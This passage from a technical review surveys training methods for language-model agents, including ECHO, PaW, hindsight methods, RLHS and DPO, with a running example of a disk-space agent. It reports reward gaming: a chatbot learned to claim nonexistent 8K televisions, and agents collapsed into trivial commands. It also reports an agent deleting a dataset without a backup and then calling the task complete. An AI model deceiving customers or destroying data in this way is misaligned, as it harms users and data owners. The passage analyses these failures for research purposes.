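L_env is the cross-entropy on the terminal output. Suppose the output has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Their negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 0.83. If λ, the weight on L_env, is 0.05, this output adds about 0.04 to the loss.

The reward has no effect on L_env, so if all 16 attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the GRPO term but still learns to predict what its commands printed. The method needs no extra rollouts, no second model and no second forward pass.

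ECHO leaves out one kind of reply, the standard warning that the software running the agent adds when the agent writes a malformed command. The model memorised these warnings within about 60 training steps and learned little from them after that. Real terminal output remained useful throughout training because it contains new file names, errors and test results.

The model predicts each terminal output from the whole transcript up to that point, so an early command can affect much later predictions. Suppose the disk-space agent deletes the dataset of recordings at step 2, which prints nothing, and tries to open a recording at step 9. The terminal then prints an error saying the file doesn't exist. To predict this error, the model has to connect it to the earlier deletion. But if the agent never looks for the recordings again, ECHO provides no training signal for learning that they are gone.

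### Higher success rates from a low base

Shrivastava and colleagues trained three models on 8,770 terminal tasks, with and without the prediction loss. One of them, OT-SFT, is the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after imitation learning on expert sessions. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Starting model | Training | Familiar tasks | Internal-dev | TBLite | TerminalBench-2.0 |
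|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 54.9 | 16.2 | 9.5 | 2.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | ECHO | 63.7 | 18.9 | 11.4 | 5.17 |
| OT-SFT | GRPO | 63.5 | 18.8 | 11.6 | 7.64 |
| OT-SFT | ECHO | 73.1 | 22.7 | 12.9 | 7.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | GRPO | 60.3 | 17.9 | 9.8 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | ECHO | 65.0 | 19.8 | 15.1 | 10.79 |

The familiar tasks are new ones from the same collection as the training tasks, and the other three sets are less familiar. TerminalBench-2.0 is a public test with 89 tasks, and each agent attempted every task five times. ECHO roughly doubled the two Qwen3 models' success rates on it, but from very low starting rates. The smaller model succeeded in 23 of 445 attempts instead of 12, and the larger one in 48 instead of 23, so even the best of these agents failed almost nine times in ten.

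The standard error of each TerminalBench-2.0 score is about 1.5 percentage points, so the smaller model's gain of 2.5 points could easily be partly luck. The larger model's gain of 5.6 points is harder to explain as luck. OT-SFT hardly improved on this test, although it gained nearly 10 points on familiar tasks.

ECHO also provided some of the benefit of expert demonstrations. Qwen3-8B with ECHO did about as well as OT-SFT with GRPO on the first three sets, without training on any expert sessions. On TerminalBench-2.0, it closed only half of the gap. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn how terminals respond from its own commands, but that expert demonstrations still help with strategy, such as what to try first and when to stop.

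### Predicting another model's terminal

To find out whether the agents had learned to predict, Shrivastava and colleagues collected 2,168 rollouts from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. They then measured the cross-entropy that each trained agent gave to the terminal's replies. GRPO alone barely changed this number from its value before reward training. ECHO reduced it for every starting model on all three sets:

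| Tasks | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after ECHO | Qwen3-14B before | Qwen3-14B after ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Internal-dev | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| TBLite | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

For Qwen3-14B, the drop from 0.24 to 0.07 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 79 to 93 per cent. On the internal-dev tasks it rose only from 68 to 73 per cent, so some of what the agent learned about familiar tasks carried over, but most of it didn't.

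Testing an agent's predictions on another model's rollouts is fairer than testing them on its own. An agent that only ran one trivial command would predict its own terminal's output perfectly but do badly on commands another model chose.

However, the model sees the correct beginning of each reply before it predicts the rest. Once the terminal has printed "No such file or", the word "directory" is easy to predict. The average therefore reflects both how well the model knows what a command does and how well it knows the wording of terminal messages, and a model could improve it a good deal by learning the wording alone.

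### Training without any reward

Shrivastava and colleagues also trained their best 8-billion-parameter ECHO agent for up to 100 more steps with the reward term switched off. The agent still ran commands, but it learned only to predict the replies and received no signal about whether it had solved a task.

The agent's success rate rose by 3.8 percentage points on familiar tasks. It also rose by 10.0 points on PyTerm, a set of Python tasks where it had started at about 11 per cent, and by 5.2 points on internal-dev, but fell by 3.9 points on TBLite. These figures are the best changes the researchers saw during the extra training, so they may somewhat overstate the agent's improvement, and even the best change on TBLite was a decline.

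On the three less familiar sets, the researchers kept only rollouts in which every command was valid. Without this filter, the agent spent much of its time on malformed commands and loops, and learned to predict its own failures. They suspect that training on TBLite went wrong for a different reason. A failing Python script usually prints an error pointing to the faulty line, so predicting the error is close to knowing what to fix. TBLite tasks depend more on settings, files and running programs that the terminal doesn't show.

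### PaW and unpredictable words

In June 2026, Lu and colleagues introduced PaW ("policy and world modeling"), which also adds a prediction loss to reward training but tries to focus it on replies worth predicting. PaW has three parts.

PaW selects the steps at which the agent was least certain what to do. It averages −log q over the tokens of each action, where q is the probability the agent gave to the token it wrote. PaW keeps the 75 per cent of steps with the highest averages, on the assumption that the agent has little left to learn from actions it takes almost automatically.

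PaW's loss gives little weight to tokens that look impossible to predict. In WebShop, for example, replies contain random product codes that a model couldn't guess however well it understood shopping. Cross-entropy produces its largest gradients on these tokens. If p is the probability the model gives the correct token, the gradient on that token's logit (its raw score in the network) has size 1 − p. PaW replaces −log p with 1 − p as the loss, which changes the size of the gradient to p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is. PaW also ignores any token with a probability above 0.2, because training the model to be more confident could make it memorise details.

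| Probability of the correct token | Push under cross-entropy | Push under PaW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A product code with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets a hundredth of the push it would get under cross-entropy.

Finally, the weight on prediction falls as the agent succeeds more often. For each group of attempts at a task, the weight is 1 minus the ratio of the average reward to the maximum reward. If all eight attempts fail, the weight is 1 (or slightly more, because invalid actions carry a small penalty). If two succeed, it is about 0.75, and if all eight succeed, it is 0.

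Lu and colleagues tested PaW with GRPO and with GIGPO, a related algorithm that also compares individual steps. These are average success rates over three training runs, in per cent:

| Model and algorithm | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with PaW | WebShop | WebShop with PaW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 70.0 | 77.9 | 60.6 | 68.6 |
| 1.5 billion, GIGPO | 87.6 | 90.4 | 66.2 | 75.3 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 77.6 | 80.6 | 66.5 | 70.5 |
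| 7 billion, GIGPO | 90.8 | 91.8 | 73.8 | 76.7 |

The gains were smaller for the larger model, and some are within the variation between runs. On questions that required a search engine, PaW added 0.9 points to GRPO's average at both model sizes tested. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained by far the most, scoring 4.0 per cent on WebShop with GRPO and 62.2 per cent with PaW. It had almost never earned a reward, so GRPO had little signal to train on. Learning from the replies helped the model achieve its first successes, which reward training could then build on. PaW added about 2 per cent to the training time.

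PaW also improved the agent's predictions on a stricter test than cross-entropy. Lu and colleagues took 256 unseen situations in ALFWorld and asked the model which of eight replies would follow a given action. The seven wrong replies were the real results of other actions in the same situation, so the model could not find the right one just by knowing how replies are usually worded. The untrained model chose correctly 28 per cent of the time, the GRPO model 22 per cent and the PaW model 42 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. Reward training alone, as in the GRPO model, may therefore have made the model slightly worse at telling apart the effects of its actions.

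All three parts of PaW could work against learning about rare harm. Suppose the disk-space agent has become almost certain to delete the largest folder. PaW might then drop that step as too routine. If all eight attempts pass the disk check, the weight on prediction is 0, even if every attempt destroyed the recordings. And if the terminal printed an unexpected message about lost data, its tokens would have the same tiny effect on training as a product code, even though that message may be the most important line of output. Giving unlikely tokens so little weight hardly matters in WebShop, where, of 1,000 tokens with the lowest probabilities, 81 per cent were surface details such as product codes and only 0.2 per cent carried information critical to the task.

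### The drift towards predictable outcomes

Choosing λ is difficult because the same weights have to predict and act. Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven values, and those between 0.01 and 0.05 worked best. Below that range, the prediction loss had too little influence. At 0.1, the agents stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, some collapsed into pointless behaviour whose results were easy to predict. For example, an agent can predict every reply without solving any tasks if it keeps telling the terminal to print "hello".

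The prediction loss changes the probabilities that the model gives to replies, but it has no term that directly rewards choosing commands with easily predicted replies. More likely, the agent starts issuing trivial commands because strong prediction updates disturb the weights it also uses to act. Once the commands are trivial, the prediction loss is already low and does nothing to correct them. If every attempt fails, GRPO has no signal to correct them either.

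Plain cross-entropy also caused trouble in PaW. When Lu and colleagues used it in place of their own loss, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 68.5 per cent on ALFWorld and 57.2 per cent on WebShop, below GRPO alone. They blame overfitting to noisy tokens. The weight may also have contributed, since PaW's starts near 1 for an agent that mostly fails, while ECHO's is 0.05. (The environments and the averaging differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.)

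Prime Intellect's *True Agents Model the World* (2026) describes the AI company's early runs with ECHO. In one environment, agents write programs in Forth, a little-used programming language, and can run their code or search the documentation. The company changed this environment between experiments and attributes some of the differences to chance, so the results are suggestive at best. The safe prediction weight seems to vary by model. GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, began to collapse after about 50 steps with a weight of 0.05. With a weight of 0.005, it usually did better on the test problems than the model trained on reward alone, until its score dropped after around 500 steps. A 4-billion-parameter model tolerated a weight of 1.0.

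### Replies that a model can only memorise

Prime Intellect expected prediction to help most when a reply is complex but follows rules. For example, a model that understands the programming language Forth can work out what a new program will print. Training on search results may only teach the model to memorise them, because it can't work out the text of a web page it has never seen.

The results partly fit this. The small model, trained on Forth problems at difficulty levels 0 to 5, did better on level 6 when it had also learned to predict what its code would do. In a run where the loss covered only the replies to code, it showed no sign of overfitting after more than 38 passes through the training problems. A similar run where the loss also covered the documentation searches collapsed after about 600 steps.

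In the company's web-search environment, prediction with a weight of 0.05 at first improved results on new questions, contrary to the company's expectations. After about one pass through the data, the training reward rose faster but test results fell sharply, which is consistent with the model having begun to memorise pages. Developers usually reuse the same tasks many times in reward training, so they may need to limit prediction to tools whose replies follow rules, or stop it early.

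Prime Intellect also tried switching off the reward term. This clearly made the agents worse at their tasks, unlike the extra training in ECHO. The difference may be that Shrivastava and colleagues started from an agent that had already gone through 500 steps of reward training with ECHO. Prime Intellect recommends never setting the reward term to zero.

### Choosing what to predict

*Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selects parts of each reply instead of whole steps. The method splits a reply into sentences or, for a shopping page, into blocks such as product descriptions. It shows the model one part at a time and measures how probable that part makes the agent's actual next response. A part that makes the response much more probable presumably contains something the agent relied on. The method trains the model to predict only the parts that score more than half a standard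 deviation above the average for that reply.

The loss then gives more weight to parts that the model predicts badly. A part whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1, while one with a typical probability of 0.2 gets 0.8. In PaW, the least predictable tokens have the least effect on training, but Ran and colleagues can emphasise them because their selection should already have removed the product codes.

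They compared this method with ECHO and with reward training alone. These are average scores on questions that require several searches, and success rates on WebShop, in per cent:

| Model | Test | GRPO | With ECHO | With selected targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Multi-step questions | 18.9 | 17.7 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | WebShop | 37.8 | 40.4 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Multi-step questions | 35.8 | 38.2 | 40.5 |
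| Qwen3-8B | WebShop | 43.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |

Across all models and algorithms tested, ECHO scored below reward training alone in 7 of 16 comparisons on question answering, always with models of under 2 billion parameters. Selecting the prediction targets beat both ECHO and reward training alone every time, though sometimes by less than a point. Small models may have too little capacity to predict everything and still act well. Search results are also the kind of reply that Prime Intellect found easy to overfit, so these tests are harder for ECHO than terminal tasks.

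The selection has a weakness that matters for safety, because it judges a line of output by what the agent did next. Suppose the disk-space agent deletes the dataset and the system replies with three lines:

| Line of the reply | Support for the agent's next response |
|---|---|
| 61 GB free | −0.4 |
| 1 folder deleted | −1.0 |
| Warning: no backup found | −1.6 |

The agent then responds that the task is complete. The average support is −1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so a line needs a score above about −0.75 to qualify, and only the line reporting free space does. The agent ignored the warning, so training doesn't teach it to expect the warning next time. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures correlation, not causation, and suggest that interventions could identify which information affects a decision.

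### Does better prediction cause better performance?

ECHO's agents became better at both predicting and acting, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. The prediction loss changes the network in many ways, and some of them could help the agent act whether or not its predictions are right. The model that improved more at prediction also didn't always improve more at acting. ECHO reduced the cross-entropy of Qwen3-8B more than that of Qwen3-14B on all three sets, yet Qwen3-14B gained more than twice as much on TerminalBench-2.0. GRPO alone improved success with almost no change in prediction, so better prediction isn't the only way to improve.

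Lu and colleagues ran two controls with false outcomes, training one version of PaW on replies shuffled among the actions and another on random tokens. With shuffled replies, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 72.2 per cent on ALFWorld and 61.2 per cent on WebShop. With random tokens, it scored 69.8 and 60.8 per cent. Both versions scored close to GRPO alone (70.0 and 60.6) and well below PaW with the true replies (77.9 and 68.6). This is good evidence that most of PaW's gain depends on matching each action with its real result. Shrivastava and colleagues report no such control for ECHO.

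Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, reached a very different result in September. They studied methods that train on prediction alone, including one modelled on RWML, which rewards a written prediction for resembling the real outcome. One version used real outcomes. Another used outcomes from unrelated steps, and a third ignored the prediction and gave a reward by coin flip. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, in per cent:

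| Training | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 56.2 | 45.8 |
| Real outcomes | 37.3 | 83.9 | 57.0 |
| Mismatched outcomes | 34.6 | 83.2 | 27.3 |
| Coin flips | 30.4 | 87.2 | 52.8 |

Mismatched outcomes made the model much worse at predicting, but it kept almost nine-tenths of the improvement in single attempts. With coin flips, it kept nearly three-quarters. When the prompt didn't list the permitted actions, the success rate was lowest with real outcomes, at 9.0 per cent, compared with 14.5 per cent for mismatched outcomes and 14.3 per cent for coin flips. A terminal agent is in a similar position because nobody gives it a list of commands.

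Che and colleagues found that all three trained models considered more alternatives before acting and got stuck in loops less often. The untrained model spent 25 per cent of its steps repeating itself, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the trained models. It also failed to carry out any action on 63 per cent of its steps, compared with 14 to 20 per cent for the trained models. However, a model can learn to break out of a loop without knowing what an object such as a microwave does.

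The two sets of controls probably gave different results because they use different baseline agents. Che and colleagues compare their trained models with one that had no further training, and almost any training could have fixed many of that model's bad habits. In PaW's experiments, every agent also practises the task for reward, which should fix most of those habits anyway, so PaW's additional gains are more likely to come from the content of the replies. If this is right, the audit casts doubt on gains from prediction training alone but provides little evidence about ECHO or PaW, neither of which it tested.

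It does weaken the earlier evidence for RWML, where the control rewarded only correct formatting. A model soon learns the format, after which every answer earns the same reward and training nearly stops. Rewards assigned by coin flip keep differing between answers, so they keep changing the model, which makes them a stricter control.

The choice of what to predict may matter more than how accurate the predictions are. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent list what it believed about its environment and what it still needed to know before acting. A larger model then answered using records of other steps, and the agent trained on these answers before imitation and reward training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 83.1 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 76.8 per cent after training to predict the next observation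 and 74.0 per cent with neither. Answers drawn from many steps can include facts that no single observation reveals, such as what is needed before an object can be heated. However, the larger model wrote the answers, so some of the gain could have come from its knowledge.

Some researchers think an agent's writing shows it using predictions to choose its actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that reward training on prediction raised a model's accuracy on TerminalBench-2.0 rollouts from 69.9 to 78.3 per cent, and also raised its success on tasks. In one task, a mail server was rejecting messages to unknown recipients. The trained model reasoned that changing the delivery route wouldn't help because the server checks the recipient first, so the model changed the list of recipients instead. The untrained model predicted this wrongly. The paper presents such results as direct evidence that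 better prediction caused the gains. The results are consistent with that, but the training changed both the model's predictions and its choices, and nobody tested whether altering a prediction would change the choice.

A written forecast doesn't always determine what an agent does. In an example from Che and colleagues, an agent trained on mismatched outcomes had to heat an apple. It wrote that the microwave wouldn't work and considered the stove, but then used the microwave. The microwave heated the apple, and the agent went on to complete the task.

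## Judging an action by what happened afterwards

An agent can also learn from the result of an action without predicting it. ECHO trains the model to predict the reply to a command, whereas hindsight methods show the model the reply, or some later result, and use it to correct the command. Early Experience's reflection method partly works this way, since the model explains the expert's choice after seeing what the alternatives led to.

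### Turning a miss into an example

The idea is older than language-model agents. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm would learn only that the shot failed, but the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The paper's method is for agents that receive a goal with each task. In its simplest version, it stores every step of a run twice, once with the original goal and once with the goal changed to wherever the run ended. The changed copy is still valid training data because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do.

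In one test, each action flipped one bit in a row, and the agent got a reward of −1 at every step until the row matched a random target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent would almost never see a success. A standard learner solved the task with up to 13 bits, and with relabelling it solved the task with up to 50. Relabelling also let a simulated robot arm learn to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box almost perfectly from pass-or-fail rewards. The same learner solved none of these tasks without it.

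Relabelling can make an unreliable action look better than it is. Suppose a command meant to install a program succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts and otherwise leaves a broken file. Relabelling adds another 30 successes at installing the program, but records the 70 failures again as successes at leaving a broken file. As a result, 60 of the 130 records for installing are successes, or 46 per cent instead of 30. *ARCHER* (2018), which tries to counter bias in hindsight replay, cites the psychologist Fischhoff's 1975 work on a similar bias in people, who overestimate how likely an event was once they know it happened.

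### Re-scoring an answer after seeing the error

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, apply hindsight to the individual tokens of a language model's answer. The model answers a question, and software returns feedback, such as an error message with a line number. The same model then reads the question again along with the feedback. It doesn't write a new answer, but calculates how probable each token of the old one is now. The model with the feedback acts as the teacher, and the model without it is the student. Each token gets the advantage

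A = log [π(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) / π(token | question, earlier tokens)].

In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Its code included n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Suppose the token that brings n into the range has a probability of 0.8 without this feedback and 0.1 with it. That token's advantage is then −2.1, while tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get about 0. Under GRPO, all of these tokens would get the same penalty. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the model gives the better answer without the feedback. The loss doesn't cover the feedback, so the model gets no direct practice at predicting errors.

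On 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the method scored 48.8 per cent, compared with 41.2 per cent for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The method still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged the advantages into a single number per answer, so the gain came partly from the content of the feedback and not only from the finer credit.

With this method, a model can also learn from a problem it has not yet solved. On nine very hard problems, Hübotter and colleagues kept training the model on the feedback from its own failed attempts. It found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent for repeated sampling from the unchanged model.

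The teacher has to identify which part of a program caused an error, so it must already be fairly good at interpreting what code does. This probably explains why the gains grew with model size, and why a 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with this method than with GRPO. Training was also unstable when the teacher changed freely along with the student. The best score in that case was 36.1 per cent, compared with 50.6 per cent when the teacher stayed close to its starting point. Hübotter and colleagues warn that a model may learn nothing from uninformative or misleading feedback, and they leave long agent tasks to future work.

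As with ordinary reward training, higher scores don't show whether the student now foresees an error, such as a division by zero, or only checks for zero out of habit.

### Learning from a written critique

Human critics are usually unavailable when an agent is in use, although a program's errors often are available. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses critiques only during training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answers a question, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model criticises the answer, and the Llama model revises it. Rewarding both attempts with GRPO taught the Llama model to revise, but its first answers were mostly no better than those of a model trained with ordinary GRPO.

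The researchers tried two ways of improving the first answer. One trains the model to give the revised answer straight away. The other adds a loss for predicting the critique from the question and the answer. This second method does involve a forecast, but of what a critic will write, not of what an action will do. These are the success rates of first answers, in per cent:

| Test | Reward only | Training on revised answers | Predicting critiques |
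|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME24 (competition maths) | 5.8 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The gains were large on puzzles that resembled the training tasks and much smaller in maths. Training on revised answers worked much less well when the critique contained only a verdict of correct or incorrect, so the explanation mattered. However, the critic was almost 30 times larger than the learner, and some of the improvement may have come from its greater knowledge.

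Training on revised answers can also fail when the critiques make nearly every revision correct. If 95 per cent of revised answers are correct, all eight answers in a group will be correct 66 per cent of the time, and GRPO then has no differences in score to learn from. Song and colleagues instead compare each revision with the average score of the first attempts. If a quarter of those were correct, a correct revision gets an advantage of +0.75.

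Another difficulty is that the model could see the critique when it wrote the revision. The standard correction multiplies the probability ratios of all the tokens in an answer. Over 100 tokens, a ratio of 1.1 per token grows to almost 14,000, while 0.9 shrinks to about 0.00003, so a few answers can dominate training. Song and colleagues got better results by dropping the correction and accepting some bias.

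### Training on the user's next message

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains such an agent while people use it, judging each action by what follows. A judge model reads the action and the next user message or tool result, then votes +1, −1 or 0. If that message or result contains a useful correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns it into a short hint. The agent's model then re-scores its earlier answer with the hint in its context, much as in Hübotter and colleagues' method. Training combines the votes, which are available for most actions, with the hints, which are rarer but more specific.

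In the main test, language models played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with a preference they didn't state at first. The student, for example, disliked bold text and numbered lists. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the agent's first reply satisfied the user three times in a row. When one model served all three users, the average was 10.3 sessions with scores and hints, 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Two systems that stored preferences in a memory, without changing the model, took 14.5 and 14.9 sessions.

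When the researchers trained a separate model for each user, the combined method took 15.0 sessions and the memory systems took 15.1, so the advantage disappeared. Also, the preferences were about style, and a wrong guess did no damage.

Bad hints are the main danger. With a 32-billion-parameter model, choosing among candidate hints at random took an average of 16.1 sessions, slightly more than using scores alone (15.8). Wang and colleagues therefore choose the hint that changes the model's likely next words least, which reduced the average to about 12.5. They also cap how much a hint can affect any token. Without that cap, answers in one tool-use experiment kept getting longer, until half of them reached the maximum length.

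### Rating advice after its consequences

Preference training often relies on ratings that people give immediately, before they know how the advice will turn out. They have to guess, and the advice itself affects the guess, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by making a bad purchase sound good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, have evaluators rate the advice after a simulation of what happened next. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.)

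In the main test, a chatbot has access to the features of three products, and a customer has to ask about them before deciding what to buy. In training, Llama-3.1-70B stands in for the human evaluator. It chooses a product, simulates the outcome and then picks the better of two conversations. Each chatbot learns from 10,000 of these comparisons.

A separate measure, true utility, is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product they buy doesn't meet their requirement. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If a customer pays $1,500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,200, the true utility is 0.8.

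After training on immediate ratings, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true utility of −0.71. For instance, it had learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Training on hindsight ratings raised the true utility to 0.18.

The researchers then tested two versions of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on 200 people in an imaginary shop:

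| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, although one gave much worse advice. The evidence that delaying the rating helped is good because real people made the decisions, but they chose from a few set questions and read prepared answers.

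The simulator forecasts the consequences during training, so the chatbot doesn't have to. When the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model replaced the much larger simulator, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12 but stayed positive. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead, because the simulator isn't shown the conversation, so the chatbot can't influence its forecast. But a consequence that the simulator leaves out can't affect the rating. The shop was an easy case because the simulator mainly had to establish whether a product met a stated requirement. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect may need more elaborate simulations.

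### When the loss appears a week later

Suppose the disk-space agent deletes the dataset, the disk check passes, and the user thanks the agent. A week later, an analyst tries to open the deleted recordings.

| Method | What training records on the first Monday | What it records a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight relabelling | A correct example of freeing 60 GB | Nothing, because the run is over |
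| Self-distillation | A successful run, which can serve as a model solution for failed ones | Nothing, unless somebody connects the loss to the old run |
| Written critique | An objection, if the critic notices that there is no backup | Nothing, because the critic has already finished |
| OpenClaw-RL | Probably +1, from the user's thanks | Perhaps −1, but for a different action |
| RLHS | A low rating, if the simulation includes the analyst and the missing backup | Nothing, because training used a simulated outcome |

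Self-distillation could even spread the mistake. When an attempt fails, Hübotter and colleagues show the teacher a successful attempt at the same task if there is one. In the earlier group of eight, two of the six successful rollouts deleted the dataset. If the software picks one of the six at random to correct a rollout that freed too little space, there is a one-in-three chance that it picks one that deleted the dataset.

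OpenClaw-RL may penalize the wrong action because it scores each turn by the message that follows it. When the analyst asks for the recordings, the agent might search the disk and correctly report that they are gone. The analyst's angry reply could then give that report a −1, while the earlier deletion keeps its +1.

RLHS can bring the loss forward, but only if the simulation runs for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping after N steps. If γ is the discount on each further step and R is the range of possible rewards, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is wrong by at most

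γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ).

With one step per day, γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit falls from 4.8 after six days to 0.38 after 30. A loss worth 1 on day 7 counts as 0.9⁷, or 0.48, and a simulation has to run for at least seven days to include it. The result assumes that the evaluator sees what really happens within the N steps, so it doesn't apply if the simulator wrongly supplies a backup.

Developers could instead keep the old transcript and add the analyst's complaint to it as feedback. The self-teacher could then lower the probability of the deletion command itself. But somebody would first have to find out which of the past week's commands deleted the folder, and the model may have changed since then. In their experiments, Hübotter and colleagues trained on fresh attempts from the current model, though they also describe a way to adapt the method to older ones.

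Even prompt and accurate feedback can reward luck. In the earlier example of 100 servers, an agent that deletes every dataset without checking for a backup gets 30 outcomes that look fine and 70 losses. If each fine outcome earns a reward of +1 and each loss earns −1, the average is −0.4, so training on all 100 would discourage the deletion. But people who have lost nothing rarely report it, and some who have lost data may not notice for months, or may assume a colleague moved the folder. If training counts silence as approval and only 20 of the 70 losses lead to a complaint, the average becomes +0.6, and training encourages the agent to delete datasets without checking.

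## How suppression training works and what it leaves in place

Suppression training needs only a label on the action itself, whereas hindsight methods need a person or program to find out what the action led to. If a developer labels the dataset deletion as bad, training can make the model less likely to issue that command, even if no agent has ever run it.

### Ratings, refusals and penalties

The most elaborate form starts from human ratings. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model first learns from demonstrations. People then compare pairs of its answers, and a separate network called the reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that

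P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If one answer scores 2 points more than another, the model expects people to prefer it 88 per cent of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

A reward model may well learn something about harm if the raters marked down commands that lose data. But the language model receives only the score, and the finished agent doesn't contain the reward model.

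Refusal training uses similar methods. Developers pair a dangerous request with a refusal and train the model either to imitate the refusal or to prefer it to an answer that complies.

Sometimes developers have only examples of what they don't want. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) names two methods for this case, unlikelihood training and Cringe. Reward training also penalises outputs whenever a rollout gets a negative advantage.

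### What the DPO loss contains

Rafailov and colleagues' own method, DPO, leaves out the reward model. They start from a known result about the last stage of RLHF. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, the best possible policy gives each answer y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

Solving this for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the reward model. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training minimises

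L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]).

Suppose y⁺ clears the package cache and y⁻ deletes the dataset. At the start, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the probability of the first command from 20 to 76.5 per cent and lowers that of the second from 40 to 2.8 per cent, the logarithms become 1.34 and −2.66. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.51.

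The loss depends on the situation, two outputs and a label for which is better, but not on the resulting state s′. If the dataset had a backup and the rater disliked the command for some other reason, every number above would be the same. The rater may have thought carefully about the lost recordings, but the training data includes only which command they chose.

### Penalising one deletion command

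A terminal usually offers several ways to delete the same folder. Suppose the disk-space agent chooses among four commands, two of which destroy the dataset, and the developers penalise one of those two. Suppose also that each command has its own raw score, which training can change separately. A penalty of size 1 lowers the marked command's score by 1 − p, where p is its probability, and raises each other command's score by that command's own probability. These are the chances of each command, in per cent:

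| Command | Before | After one penalty | After three penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the dataset (penalised command) | 40.0 | 22.4 | 2.5 |
| Delete the dataset (another command) | 30.0 | 41.4 | 63.9 |
| Clear the cache | 20.0 | 24.9 | 25.2 |
| Delete the build folder | 10.0 | 11.3 | 8.4 |

The penalised command has almost disappeared, but the total chance of losing the recordings has fallen only from 70 to 66 per cent. If the network instead treated the two deletion commands as one act, so that each penalty made both less likely, three penalties would reduce the total to 24 per cent.

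DPO works better than a bare penalty here because it also includes a good alternative. In the earlier example, training raised the cache command's score by 2 and lowered the rejected command's by 2, which cut the probability of the other deletion command from 30 to 16 per cent. But that command's score didn't change, and it is still three times as likely as deleting the build folder. If the cache were empty and the agent kept the same proportions among its remaining options, it would delete the dataset 78 per cent of the time.

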